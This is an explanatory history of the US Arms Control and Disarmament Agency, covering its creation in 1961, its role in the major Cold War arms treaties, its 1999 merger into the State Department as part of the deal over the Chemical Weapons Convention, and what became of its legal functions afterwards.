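# The abolition of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the loss of arms control expertise

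## What was the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and why was it independent?

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was an independent federal agency. It advised the president on limiting weapons, prepared and ran negotiations with other countries, and studied how to check that those countries kept their agreements. Congress created it on 26 September 1961 at the request of President John F. Kennedy. It worked on most of the major arms treaties of the Cold War. It closed on 1 April 1999, when its staff and duties passed to the State Department.

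### Arms control and verification

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, along with the negotiation, monitoring and enforcement that support them. Disarmament, the older word, suggests getting rid of weapons altogether. The U.S. Congress' *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961), which created the agency, gives both terms a single definition. It covers identifying, inspecting and eliminating armaments, but only "under international agreement", so it excludes cuts that a country makes on its own.

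Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A country can collect some of that evidence from a distance, with satellites, seismographs and other intelligence sources. Other evidence requires on-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit another's facilities under treaty rules.

The difference shaped the first serious negotiation, over a ban on nuclear tests. *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) collects the recollections of officials who worked on arms control from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's, with notes on the events they described. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that 160 monitoring stations could detect underground explosions down to one kiloton, but that explosions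 below five kilotons might be mistaken for earthquakes unless inspectors visited the site. For the next five years, Washington and Moscow argued about how many such visits a treaty should allow.

Morton Halperin, a Defense Department official under President Lyndon Johnson, recalled that the CIA had long refused to monitor any arms agreements, because accusing the Soviet Union of a violation would reveal how the CIA knew. The United States could consider a treaty that relied on its own intelligence rather than inspectors only after the CIA's director, Richard Helms, dropped that objection.

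### How Washington reaches a position

Several US departments and agencies share the work of arms control. The State Department deals with foreign governments, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff are responsible for the forces that a treaty would limit, the intelligence agencies monitor compliance, and in the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission built the warheads. These bodies work out a common US position through the interagency process, in meetings led by the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. In the Kennedy and Johnson years, the senior interagency forum for arms control was the Committee of Principals, made up of the heads of the departments concerned.

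Halperin's account of biological weapons shows how much can depend on the way an issue enters that process. In about 1968 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, proposing a ban. McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs, the Joint Chiefs asked the Army, and the Army asked the people who ran its biological weapons programme, who replied that they could accept no limits. McNamara was already managing a war and had no reason to fight over the issue, and Rusk would not ask Johnson to overrule the Pentagon. In 1969 the NSC staff under President Richard Nixon instead asked every department for the arguments for and against a range of options. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs then had to defend his view in front of the president. He conceded that the military could do without the weapons, and Nixon gave them up. Halperin concluded that presidents get their way on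 the very largest questions whatever the procedure, and that procedure matters most for questions just below those in importance.

### Who does the work, and what they know

The State Department has two career systems: the Civil Service, whose specialists can stay in one field for decades, and the Foreign Service, whose diplomats rotate between posts every few years. The 1961 Act let the agency hire under civil service law, take on certain categories of Foreign Service officer, and borrow staff from other agencies, including the armed forces. Thomas Pickering, later one of the best-known American diplomats, was a junior Foreign Service officer on assignment to the agency when he joined the team drafting its first test ban treaties in 1962, and he then rotated to another post.

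The distinction matters because much of the knowledge in this field is tacit, meaning that people hold it through practice and documents do not fully record it. Reading seismic records is an example. In 1962 the geophysicist Frank Press showed that the Air Force had miscalibrated its readings of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which directly affected estimates of how many suspicious events a treaty would have to deal with. Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, said such calibration is hard to do right.

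Institutional memory is a wider term that covers what an organisation can still recall and use from its past work through its staff, files and routines. ACDA's files supported it poorly. According to the National Archives' *Records of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (RG 383)*, the agency had no central filing system and each office kept its own records, so a researcher must first work out which office handled a subject. An official who needed to know why the United States had taken a position ten years earlier would presumably have done better to ask a colleague who had been there.

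### The 1961 Act

When the test ban talks began in 1958, the State Department had almost nobody to assign to them. Spurgeon Keeny, then on the staff of President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser, recalled that the department's people in the field could be counted on one hand, and that they had other responsibilities too. Eisenhower knew that the Defense Department opposed a ban, so he bypassed the National Security Council system and ran the scientific conference through his science adviser's office.

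During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy and other Democrats complained that the government employed great numbers of people to prepare for war and hardly any to work on peace, and Kennedy proposed an arms control research institute. Eisenhower responded shortly before the election by creating a US Disarmament Administration. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist whom the State Department moved there against his wishes, recalls in ADST's *Stopping the Madness Through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016), an extract from a diplomatic oral history collection, that it had perhaps 40 or 50 people. He says it was part of the State Department, with some autonomy, because a separate agency would have needed a law and there was no time to pass one.

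Kennedy asked John McCloy, a Republican lawyer and banker who had been US High Commissioner in postwar Germany, to design a permanent body. McCloy studied the question for five months and drafted a bill, which Kennedy sent to Congress on 29 June 1961. The bill proposed a "United States Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security". Sonnenfeldt recalled that some members of Congress thought disarmament was "kooky" and feared that it would lead the country to disarm alone. They wanted an agency that would control arms, and the compromise was to put both "arms control" and "disarmament" in the name.

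The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 14 on 8 September and the House by 290 to 54 on 19 September. But on the day the Senate passed the bill, it only narrowly rejected an amendment by Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican, to strip the agency of its authority to conduct, support or coordinate studies on disarmament. Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* (1961), an entry in a database of roll calls, records that the amendment failed by 43 votes to 46. If two senators who opposed it had switched sides, the agency would have lost what became the first function in its statute.

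Congress added its own safeguards to the Act. Only a treaty or further legislation could oblige the United States to disarm or limit its forces. The Act also provided for a General Advisory Committee of up to fifteen members, which Sonnenfeldt understood as a check against an agency full of "peaceniks". McCloy became its chairman, and Kennedy chose another Republican, the industrialist and former defence official William Foster, as the agency's first director.

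### Why Kennedy kept it out of the State Department

Kennedy (1961) gave his official reasons in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*. The subject needed continuing presidential attention, a larger effort and a wider range of skills than the government then had, and close working links with the State and Defense Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Not with a bang but a whimper*, an editorial published by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, as the agency closed, Kennedy rejected placing the agency in the State Department because the Foreign Service dominated the department and cared more about relations with individual countries than about other ways of achieving security.

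This argument is about incentives, and it could hold even if no one in the State Department was hostile to arms control. An official whose job is to keep West Germany content will see a proposed treaty first as a source of trouble with West Germany. If that official also decides which proposals go to the secretary of state, the treaty may never reach the president as an option.

Congress enacted a compromise. The director was "the principal adviser to the Secretary of State and the President" on arms control and had primary responsibility for it within the government, but "under the direction of the Secretary of State". Koplow, in *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, calls this the "dual hat". Kennedy wrote in his letter that the director could go directly to the president, provided that he told the secretary of state when he did so and what he advised. The director would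 report to the secretary with no official in between and would attend every NSC meeting on disarmament. The Act also allowed the president to set up a procedure for the director to bring him a recommendation when the agency could not settle a major disagreement with another part of the government, such as the Pentagon or the State Department.

Goodby, a former member of ACDA's staff, points out in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the State Department lost most of its supporters of a test ban when the Disarmament Administration moved to the independent agency. ACDA gained those diplomats and also recruited a team of scientists, which the State Department lacked. Over time, other departments set up their own arms control offices, partly, Goodby believes, to compete with ACDA.

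### Functions and size

The Act named four primary functions: research, negotiation, public information, and the running of "control systems", meaning the inspection and monitoring arrangements that a treaty might create. Other sections added policy advice and an annual report. The research mandate was broad, covering methods of detecting nuclear tests, the analysis of foreign military budgets, the training of future inspectors, better communications between governments to prevent accidental war, and the readjustment of industry if military orders fell.

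Congress later enlarged the agency's list of functions. The requirement for arms control impact statements dates to November 1975, according to the text of *22 U.S.C. Chapter 35* in the legal database CounselStack. In *Public Law 95-108* (1977), Congress declared that adequate verification should be indispensable to any arms control agreement and required the director to report on it. Later amendments added nonproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of weapons to more countries, to each function on the list (U.S. Code, 2010).

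| Duty | Origin | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1961 | Conduct, fund and coordinate studies across the government |
| Policy advice | 1961 | Prepare recommendations for the president, the secretary of state and other agency heads |
| Negotiation | 1961 | Prepare for and manage US participation in international talks |
| Control systems | 1961 | Plan inspection and monitoring arrangements and, where authorised, run them |
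| Public information | 1961 | Issue and coordinate information on arms control |
| Annual report | 1961 | Report on the agency's activities to the president, for Congress, by 31 January |
| Impact statements | 1975 | Assess what major US weapons programmes, including those above $250 million in total cost, would mean for arms control |
| Verification reports | 1977 | Tell Congress how well the United States could verify proposed and existing agreements |
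| Nonproliferation and implementation | Later amendments | Extend the original functions to nonproliferation and to the bodies that carry out treaties |

ACDA's two duties of the 1970s were in tension. It had to criticize the Pentagon's plans in its impact statements and judge its own work in its verification reports, because it negotiated treaties and also had to tell Congress to what extent the United States could detect cheating.

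A small agency had to do all this work. Congress authorised $10 million for it in 1961, to remain available until spent. Koplow puts its usual staff at 200 to 300, several times as many as the Disarmament Administration had but a tiny fraction of the staff of the departments it argued with. Koplow judges that the agency could never fully carry out the tasks in its charter.

### The agency at work

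ACDA's first success was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In the summer of 1962, the agency drafted two treaties, a comprehensive ban with elaborate inspection procedures and a shorter treaty that allowed underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The United States and Britain presented both in Geneva on 27 August, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected both. Eleven months later, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was ready to accept a limited ban. Negotiators in Moscow worked from ACDA's text and finished in ten days.

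Goodby thinks that without the agency, the decisions behind the treaty would probably have slipped to a second Kennedy term. He wrote some of the drafts, so he knows the subject closely but also has a stake in the answer. Kaysen, who was on the delegation to Moscow, named McNamara and the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, among the main advocates, and said that Foster did not seem passionate about a treaty. They also disagree about inspections. Kaysen recalled that officials endlessly debated the number of inspections and never discussed how to carry one out, whereas Goodby says inspection procedures took up most of the Committee of Principals' time in the summer of 1962. They agree that Kennedy wanted a treaty, and ACDA's most solid contribution was to have a text ready by the time Khrushchev wanted one too.

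The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is better evidence for independence, because the agency and the State Department wanted different things. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those with the weapons promise not to hand them over. At the time, the State Department's European bureau and policy planners were promoting the Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO members would operate jointly. They did so partly to satisfy West Germany's wish for equal standing in the alliance. Moscow wanted assurances that the force would not gain control over the use of the weapons. In 1964 ACDA officials argued that American support for the force was blocking the treaty. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's leading Soviet expert, answered in a memorandum to Rusk that giving Moscow such assurances would damage important US interests, mostly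 concerning Germany.

Kennedy had expected this kind of conflict. If ACDA had been part of the State Department, Thompson's memorandum would probably have ended the matter, but ACDA kept pressing. The Arms Control Association says this persistence made it possible for Johnson to order the treaty's completion over the objections of major NATO allies. The association is not a neutral source, since its president when it made this claim was Keeny, a former deputy director of ACDA. Still, the 1964 exchange supports its account of where ACDA and the State Department stood.

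Under President Johnson, ACDA had little part in preparing the first US-Soviet talks on limiting long-range nuclear forces. Halperin, Keeny and the State Department's Raymond Garthoff, none of whom then worked at ACDA, put together a US proposal through informal meetings. At the roundtable, Keeny asked about ACDA's role, and Halperin replied that it was "in and out" and "not involved in the serious meetings". The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 stopped the talks before they started.

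Nixon revived them as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and this time ACDA had a central role. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation. Keeny, by now the agency's assistant director for science and technology, ran its support for the delegation from Washington, while Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, kept control of policy through the NSC staff. The talks opened in November 1969 and ended in May 1972 with two agreements, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missile attack, on the reasoning that each side would otherwise build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The Interim Agreement capped the number of intercontinental missiles but left out missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which became a problem for later negotiators. According to the Arms Control Association, ACDA achieved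 this while the Defense Department was unenthusiastic and the State Department apathetic.

By Keeny's account, Nixon then rewarded the successful negotiators and their principal staff "by firing them all". Smith left in January 1973, and his successor, Fred Iklé, did not take office until July. The 1961 Act protected the agency's existence and its place in the process, but not the jobs of the people who had learned how to negotiate with the Soviet Union.

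### Influence that followed the president

In a 1971 interview, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal's *Arms Control Diplomacy From the FSJ Archive* (2020), Foster gave Kennedy's backing much of the credit for making the subject respectable. He added that the most important thing was having a law to work with.

Jimmy Carter had an ambitious arms control programme and a strong ACDA to pursue it, though the Senate never approved his main treaty, SALT II. The Arms Control Association says that under Ronald Reagan the agency's directors were as often opponents of arms control as advocates. Goodby, the agency's deputy director from 1981 to 1983, believes that people determined to subvert its original purpose took control of it at times, which he considers one of the standing risks of a small agency. In Reagan's second term, much of the coordination moved out of ACDA. Allen Holmes, an assistant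 secretary of state, chaired most of the interagency arms control groups because Secretary of State George Shultz wanted it that way. George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, made considerable progress with Moscow through a small circle of senior officials.

Apart from amendments, the statute was the same under all of these presidents, and the director always had the formal right to advise them, but only some of them wanted the advice. An independent agency could keep specialists together and keep a proposal alive until a president was interested, as it had with the test ban, but it could not create that interest. A hostile appointee at the top could also turn the agency against its purpose.

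ACDA's last two achievements came in the 1990s. In 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it, ACDA took the lead in winning agreement to extend it indefinitely. In 1996 it led the successful American effort to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the full ban that Kennedy had sought without success, although the United States has never ratified it. By then Bill Clinton's administration was excluding the agency from key policy meetings and leaving its senior posts unfilled. The U.S. Government Manual (1998) lists acting heads for all four of the agency's bureaus, which were responsible for nonproliferation, multilateral affairs, strategic and Eurasian affairs, and verification and intelligence.

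## Why was the agency closed, and how was it done?

President Clinton agreed to close ACDA to get a vote on a treaty he wanted, which Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, could block. The State Department had sought to absorb the agency since the start of Clinton's presidency, so the concession caused him little trouble inside his administration. The agency had also lost much of its influence by then, which left it with few defenders.

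### The 1992 reports and the first reprieve

In December 1992, a month after Clinton's election, Sherman Funk, the inspector general of both the State Department and ACDA, released a 66-page study critical of the agency, *New purposes and priorities for arms control* (ACDA, 1992). Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah who wanted to close the agency, later quoted the study's findings on the Senate floor (Hatch, 1994, *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future*). By his account, it found that the agency was failing at almost every duty the 1961 Act had given it. Its director was supposed to be the president's principal adviser on arms control, but within about a decade the secretaries of state and defense and the national security adviser had taken over that role. One director had agreed to let State Department personnel lead the main negotiations, which had "a very negative impact on the Agency".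 ACDA had never been able to do the research Congress expected, had never operated a monitoring or inspection system, and did little to inform the public.

Funk's remedy was to strengthen the agency. Tierney (1995) writes in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the reviewers interviewed hundreds of experts and found no consensus on whether a separate agency had a role. They recommended that ACDA concentrate on highly technical problems, such as dismantling the former Soviet nuclear arsenal.

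The Stimson Center, a private research group, reached a similar diagnosis the same month. Its study *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) called the agency "a shadow of its former self". Experienced staff had left, often for arms control jobs elsewhere in the government, and ACDA found it increasingly hard to recruit for its top posts. It still had an edge in multilateral diplomacy, chemical disarmament and nuclear nonproliferation. The Center worried about a further decline because the other departments had weak records on nonproliferation and on carrying out treaties, and it saw no reason to expect them to improve once ACDA was gone. Hatch cited the study in support of abolition but did not mention this warning.

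Other reviewers wanted to close the agency. *Arms Proliferation Grows, But Where Are Controls*, a 1993 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the State Department and a private commission had both recommended moving its functions into the department, and that hardly anyone had spoken up for or against the idea. Stephen Ledogar, then the US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, recalled in an oral history for ADST that Democrats and think tanks had also persuaded themselves that ACDA was a redundant Cold War agency.

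Clinton's first secretary of state, Warren Christopher, reportedly drew up a plan for the merger soon after taking office. Democrats in Congress resisted, and in May 1993 Representative Tom Lantos introduced a bill to strengthen the agency (Lantos, *Legislation to Strengthen and Revitalize the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, 1993). On 3 July, after a review, Clinton decided to "strengthen and revitalize ACDA" (Clinton, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, 1994). His decision followed two independent studies that favoured a stronger, independent agency, according to the congressional auditors (GAO, *ACDA Revitalization*, 1993). The Senate then voted to increase ACDA's authority and budget.

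Because of the reprieve, ACDA's specialists moved into the State Department together in the 1999 merger. Hatch's own bill, introduced in June 1993, would have broken up the group by sending small shares of the staff to the State and Defense Departments. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that about 30 of the agency's 220 employees would transfer, about 90 would receive severance pay, and the remaining 100 would retire or find other federal jobs.

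### Helms's campaign

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and Helms became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. At around the same time, Christopher tried again, proposing to merge three agencies into his department: ACDA, the US Information Agency (USIA), which explained American policy and culture to foreign publics, and the Agency for International Development (AID), which ran foreign aid. Vice President Al Gore, who led the administration's "reinventing government" programme, rejected the plan in early 1995. According to Government Executive's *Diplomatic Disorder* (1996), Helms was delighted that the administration was divided, and he promised in a newspaper article to support Christopher against "the bureaucrats who feel threatened".

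In March 1995 Helms announced a plan to abolish all three agencies. To force the Senate to act on it, he shut down his committee for almost four months and held up foreign aid projects. Clinton sided with the agency. In his July *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report* (Clinton, 1995), he said that two reviews had convinced him that sound policy "requires an independent, specialized, and technically competent" agency.

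The House passed a bill to abolish all three, but Democrats in the Senate blocked Helms's version. The compromise bill sent to Clinton in 1996 required him to abolish one of the three and let him choose which. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* records that most people assumed he would pick ACDA. Clinton vetoed the bill on 12 April 1996, partly because it interfered with his authority over the executive branch, and the House could not override the veto. Helms said that the agencies had won "only a stay of execution".

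### The bargain over the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It was to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate had not approved it by then, the United States would lose its say in early decisions about enforcement, and American chemical companies would face trade restrictions. Approval required two-thirds of the Senate, and Helms, who opposed the treaty, could keep it in his committee.

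On 29 January 1997 Helms wrote to the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, that "top Republican priorities" should come first. *Helms to Delay Vote On Chemical Arms Pact* (Lippman, 1997), in the Washington Post, listed these as a law restructuring the foreign policy agencies, reform of the United Nations, Senate votes on changes to two existing arms treaties, and a law to deploy a national missile defence. Administration officials told Lippman they took the letter as the opening of a negotiation.

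ACDA was the easiest thing on that list to give Helms. Christopher's successor, Madeleine Albright, had told his committee in January that she had an "open mind" about consolidation. By late March the White House and the State Department had prepared a paper of merger options, and Gore told reporters the matter was "on a short fuse", according to Government Executive's *Foreign Affairs Reorganization* (1997). The Spokesman-Review's *Chemical Weapons Treaty Revived* reported that Helms spent a day that month showing Albright around North Carolina, then announced hearings on the treaty and hinted that the Senate might still approve it in time. On 17 April the Senate leadership said it would schedule the debate for the following week. The next day the White House announced that ACDA and USIA would merge into the State Department. The Senate approved the treaty the next week.

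The White House denied that it had made a trade. At the press briefing on 18 April, a reporter asked Elaine Kamarck, Gore's senior policy adviser, whether the timing was only a coincidence. "Only coincidence," she replied, and agreed that it was a happy one. She said the administration had waited because the State Department needed reform before it could absorb other agencies (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*, 1997). That is hard to accept as the main reason. Kamarck also described the reform as work that would proceed alongside the merger, and eighteen months later the Congressional Research Service still reported wide agreement that the department suffered from weak management. Kamarck also said that officials had taken the subject up again in February, just after Helms's letter.

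People who worked in the agencies did not believe the denial. Dean Rust, who had been at ACDA for about 25 years, recalled that the administration had negotiated secretly with Congress from February to April. Ledogar called the merger "part of the price" for the treaty. Bruce Gregory, who served on the staff of a commission that advised on USIA, said Clinton had confirmed the deal in his memoirs. Helms's written demand and the timing of the two announcements, a day apart, leave little doubt that there was a deal.

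It is less clear whether ACDA would have survived without the treaty. Clinton had twice decided to keep the agency and had vetoed a bill that threatened it. But senior State Department officials had wanted the merger all along, and some people in Washington argued that the White House should write its own plan before Congress imposed a worse one. Helms's hold on the treaty probably determined the timing of the merger. The department's support for it explains why Clinton met so little resistance from his own side.

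The agency was given up to secure a treaty that it had done much to produce. The Stimson Center judged in 1992 that there would probably have been no treaty to sign without ACDA's prodding, technical expertise and institutional memory.

### From announcement to closure

Albright and ACDA's director, John Holum, worked out the terms. A new under secretary of state would take over the director's role and could attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and disagree with the secretary there. The under secretary could also write to the president, but only through the secretary. Mendelsohn, in *Clinton Announces Reorganization Plan, ACDA To Lose Independent Status*, reported that critics doubted an under secretary could keep such privileges for long. Holum said the thought of being the last director was "painful", but he supported the plan.

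Congress took eighteen months to pass the law, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with arms control. The House and Senate both approved versions in June 1997, the Senate by 90 votes to 5. By November, negotiators had settled the main disagreement over reorganisation, which was how much control the State Department should have over foreign aid. But House Republicans had attached abortion-related restrictions on family planning aid, and Clinton threatened to veto any bill that contained them. The combined bill passed the Senate by only 51 votes to 49 in April 1998, and congressional leaders held it back for months because they expected the veto.

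In October, as the session ended, Congress moved the reorganisation from the doomed bill into an enormous spending law, where it became the Foreign Affairs Reform and Restructuring Act of 1998. Clinton signed the spending law on 21 October and vetoed the original bill the same day. The U.S. Code's *Abolition of United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* abolishes the agency in a ten-word sentence, and a separate section transfers all its functions to the secretary of state.

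Keeny, the former ACDA deputy director, complained in the Arms Control Association's 1997 editorial *In Memoriam* that Clinton acted "without serious congressional or public debate". Congress had argued about the foreign affairs agencies for more than three years, but it spent most of that time on foreign aid, family planning and presidential authority, and much less on whether the president needed independent advice about arms control.

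The agency closed at midnight, at the start of 1 April 1999. It had about 250 employees, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night*, and Rust recalled that none of them lost their jobs. Some of the staff had T-shirts printed with the caption "She went before her time" and a picture of an ocean liner marked "ACDA" sinking into a sea marked "State Department".

### Why aid stayed separate and information did not

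Helms had set out to abolish three agencies. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures from late 1998.

| Agency | Created | Staff | Outcome in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA | 1961 | About 250 | Merged into the State Department on 1 April |
| USIA | 1953 | 6,828 | Merged on 1 October, except for broadcasting, which became independent |
| AID | 1961 | About 7,800, mostly contractors | Remained a separate agency under the authority of the secretary of state |

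By Gregory's account, USIA was never Helms's main target. Helms liked its information programmes and championed its broadcasting, but his wider argument for smaller government came to include the agency. The State Department scattered most of USIA's work among its own bureaus, and the regional bureaus took control of most of the money and authority for programmes abroad. The broadcasters stayed outside the department because their supporters argued that foreign audiences would not trust news that the secretary of state controlled. Gregory thought that ACDA fared better than USIA because its staff stayed largely together.

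AID was the agency Helms disliked most, and it had the most effective defence. Its administrator, Brian Atwood, argued that diplomats deal with short-term crises while development takes years of steady effort, so the State Department would be tempted to divert aid money to the latest emergency. He also said that State Department people were good observers and diplomats but "not good at managing resources or programs". When the merger talks resumed in 1997, he insisted that AID keep its own budget, its own purchasing systems and a senior official at its head. The White House plan gave him all three. The 1998 law still allowed the president to abolish AID (U.S. Code, *Reorganization plan and report*), but Clinton kept it. It lost only its press office and some administrative functions.

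AID probably survived as a separate agency because it ran projects in about 100 countries, and the State Department had little experience managing such projects. The department already had its own press officers and arms control staff, so its leaders could plausibly claim that they could do the work of USIA and ACDA. Size does not explain why AID survived, because USIA was more than twenty times as large as ACDA and was also abolished.

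### The case for closing it

Hatch and Tierney made the fullest case, and both knew the subject. Hatch had served on the Senate intelligence committee, and Tierney had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993.

Tierney argued that the agency's main work was over. Presidents Reagan and Bush had signed treaties that would take decades to carry out, and he thought the few negotiations left did not justify a separate agency with a budget of $61.2 million a year. He was wrong about the negotiations, since the agreements on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on a full test ban were still to come.

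Duplication is a better argument for closing ACDA. The shortage of experts that had helped to justify the agency in 1961 was over by 1994. Hatch counted more than 65 professionals in the office of the secretary of defense, about 100 on the CIA's arms control staff, and more than 1,000 at the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that carried out treaty inspections. He said the State Department had more people working on arms control than ACDA did. He calculated from an incomplete set of budgets that closing the agency would cut the government's arms control spending by only about 10 percent. Terrorism, human rights and international law were also complex, and none had an independent agency to argue its case.

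The two secretaries of state wanted a more coherent policy process, in which a single department handled diplomacy, arms control and public information, settled disagreements internally and gave the president one recommendation. Lawrence Eagleburger, a former secretary of state, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, both Republicans, told Congress that many of the foreign affairs agencies and programmes had grown up in response to security worries that had since faded. Saving money was a minor motive by 1997, although the phrase "reinventing government" suggested otherwise. Kamarck admitted that the savings would be small. Hatch had promised savings of $171 million over five years, but his bill, unlike Clinton's plan, would have removed most of the staff from arms control work.

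### The case for keeping it

Kennedy wanted the agency to be independent so that someone would argue for agreements that other departments disliked. Hatch's count of experts does not show that anyone else would do this, since most of the people on his list inspected sites, did research or analysed intelligence for departments with other priorities. Tierney thought it wrong to pay an agency to advocate arms control. But he accepted that departments may shade their judgments, and he wanted Congress to set up two new independent commissions, on verification and nonproliferation, to escape the "institutional biases and pressures" that executive agencies face.

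Ledogar called the decision "a close call". He saw an advantage in a single chain of command, which would spare officials low-level battles between ACDA and the State Department's bureaus. But he favored independence because he thought somebody should consider arms control apart from American relations with France or China. ACDA had also paid for most of his delegation in Geneva, and he said other agencies cared about particular issues but did not want to pay.

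Rust explained that if the secretary of state sides with a regional bureau against the department's arms control specialists, the specialists can take the issue no further. ACDA, as an independent agency, could take it to the president. Its directors seldom did so against the secretary's wishes, but they took part in policy discussions in their own right, and Rust thought that this sometimes made a difference. He still considered the administration's policy and the director's ability to work with the secretary more important than the agency's legal status.

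The Arms Control Association's editorial on the closure used NATO expansion as a warning. The State Department's leaders in the late 1990s supported arms control, but they also pushed to expand NATO. Russia reacted strongly, which endangered deep cuts in its nuclear arsenal. The association feared that a department with such conflicts would not tell the president about the harm its own policies might do. But ACDA was still independent during this push and did not stop it, so if the example shows a failure of advice, having an independent agency did not prevent that failure.

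Keeny's more practical worry, in 1997, was that once the State Department controlled the budget, hiring and relations with Congress, it would favour its other responsibilities and the advancement of Foreign Service officers at the expense of experienced arms control specialists.

### How weak the agency already was

The Arms Control Association complained of empty posts and missed meetings under Clinton. It gave no figures for either, but evidence from other sources supports both complaints.

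The best corroboration that ACDA was excluded comes from Hatch, who opposed the agency. He told the Senate in 1994 that ACDA had no one on the delegations that went to Ukraine and Russia to discuss ratifying nuclear treaties, and that it took part in regional arms control efforts only when the State Department invited it. He argued that this showed the government did not need the agency, but ACDA could not give the independent advice it was created to provide if it did not attend the meetings.

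The empty posts are harder to interpret. Acting heads ran ACDA's bureaus in 1998, but the White House had announced the merger the year before, and few people would have wanted a permanent appointment to a post that was about to disappear. But recruitment had been a problem since at least 1992. Ledogar said that after the 1994 election few people were eager for the senior jobs, partly because they doubted that a Senate under Helms's influence would confirm them. He added that "the best people began to leave" because they saw no future there.

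The agency's budget also fell, from the $61.2 million that Tierney cited in early 1995 to $41.5 million in the 1999 fiscal year, a cut of about a third. The number of staff changed less. The Congressional Budget Office counted 220 employees in 1993, and the Congressional Research Service counted about 250 in 1998 but described the number as declining, so the two offices may have counted differently. If Ledogar was right, the agency was losing its most capable people faster than one would guess from the staff totals.

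ACDA could still do important work in the fields where it had kept its specialists, as the treaty successes of 1995 and 1996 showed. But years before the merger, it had mostly lost the power to shape policy on the largest questions. The closure took away the director's statutory right to go to the president, the separate budget, and the agency's control over whom it hired and promoted. The remaining experts moved to the State Department together, so the government did not immediately lose their expertise. Some experts, however, had already left during the more than four years ACDA spent under threat of abolition. A comparison of American arms control before and after 1 April 1999 will therefore leave out part of the damage.

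## What happened to each of the agency's legal functions?

ACDA's closure removed few duties from federal law. The 1998 Act transferred to the secretary of state every function that the director, the agency or any of its offices held on the day before the merger. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also provides that any mention of ACDA's director or employees in an older law, regulation or agreement now means the secretary of state, and any mention of the agency means the State Department. These rules ensured that no duty would lapse just because Congress had forgotten to reassign it.

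Congress kept the 1961 Act in force, but some of its amendments did more than change names. The statement of purpose had described "creating a new agency of peace" to deal with the problem of armaments, and it now describes only "addressing" the problem. Congress also deleted the passage that had justified ACDA by calling for "a central organization charged by statute with primary responsibility for this field" (U.S. Code).

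In the table, "in force" means that a duty is still law and there is no clear sign that the State Department has stopped performing it. "On paper" means that the duty is still law but shows little sign of use.

| Function | Before the merger | Afterwards | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising the president, attending the NSC | Director, as principal adviser | Under secretary, as a senior adviser | On paper for long periods; use depends on the president |
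| Taking disputes between agencies to the president | Director, under a procedure the president could set up | Nobody | Ended 1 April 1999 |
| Leading negotiations | Director | Secretary of state | In force |
| Planning and running inspection systems | Director | Secretary of state | On paper; inspections are the Defense Department's work |
| Verification assessments | Director | Secretary, through an assistant secretary | In force |
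| Annual compliance report | Director | Secretary, through an assistant secretary | In force; due each 15 April |
| Research programme | Director | Secretary of state | Mostly on paper |
| Verification database | ACDA, from 1989 | State Department | On paper |
| Negotiating records | Director, from 1994 | Secretary of state | In force |
| Arms control impact statements | Director, until 1994 | Nobody | Ended 30 April 1994 |
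| Advisory committee | Outside advisers to ACDA | Nobody | Ended 1 April 1999 |
| World military expenditures report | ACDA | State Department | Ended 27 December 2021 |

### The right to advise the president

The director's right to advise was the hardest function to transfer, because its value depended on the director being outside the State Department. The director ranked with a deputy secretary of state and could go directly to the president. The 1998 Act gave a version of this role to the under secretary for arms control and international security.

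That official sits much lower in the hierarchy. *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State*, a 2008 report by former officials Wulf, Rust and Ward, points out that the under secretary is subordinate to the deputy secretary and is one of six under secretaries. The post also ranks below the under secretary for political affairs, who oversees the regional bureaus. Arms control is only part of the job. A 2004 State Department description of the post also includes arms transfers, security assistance and the use of American forces in peacekeeping.

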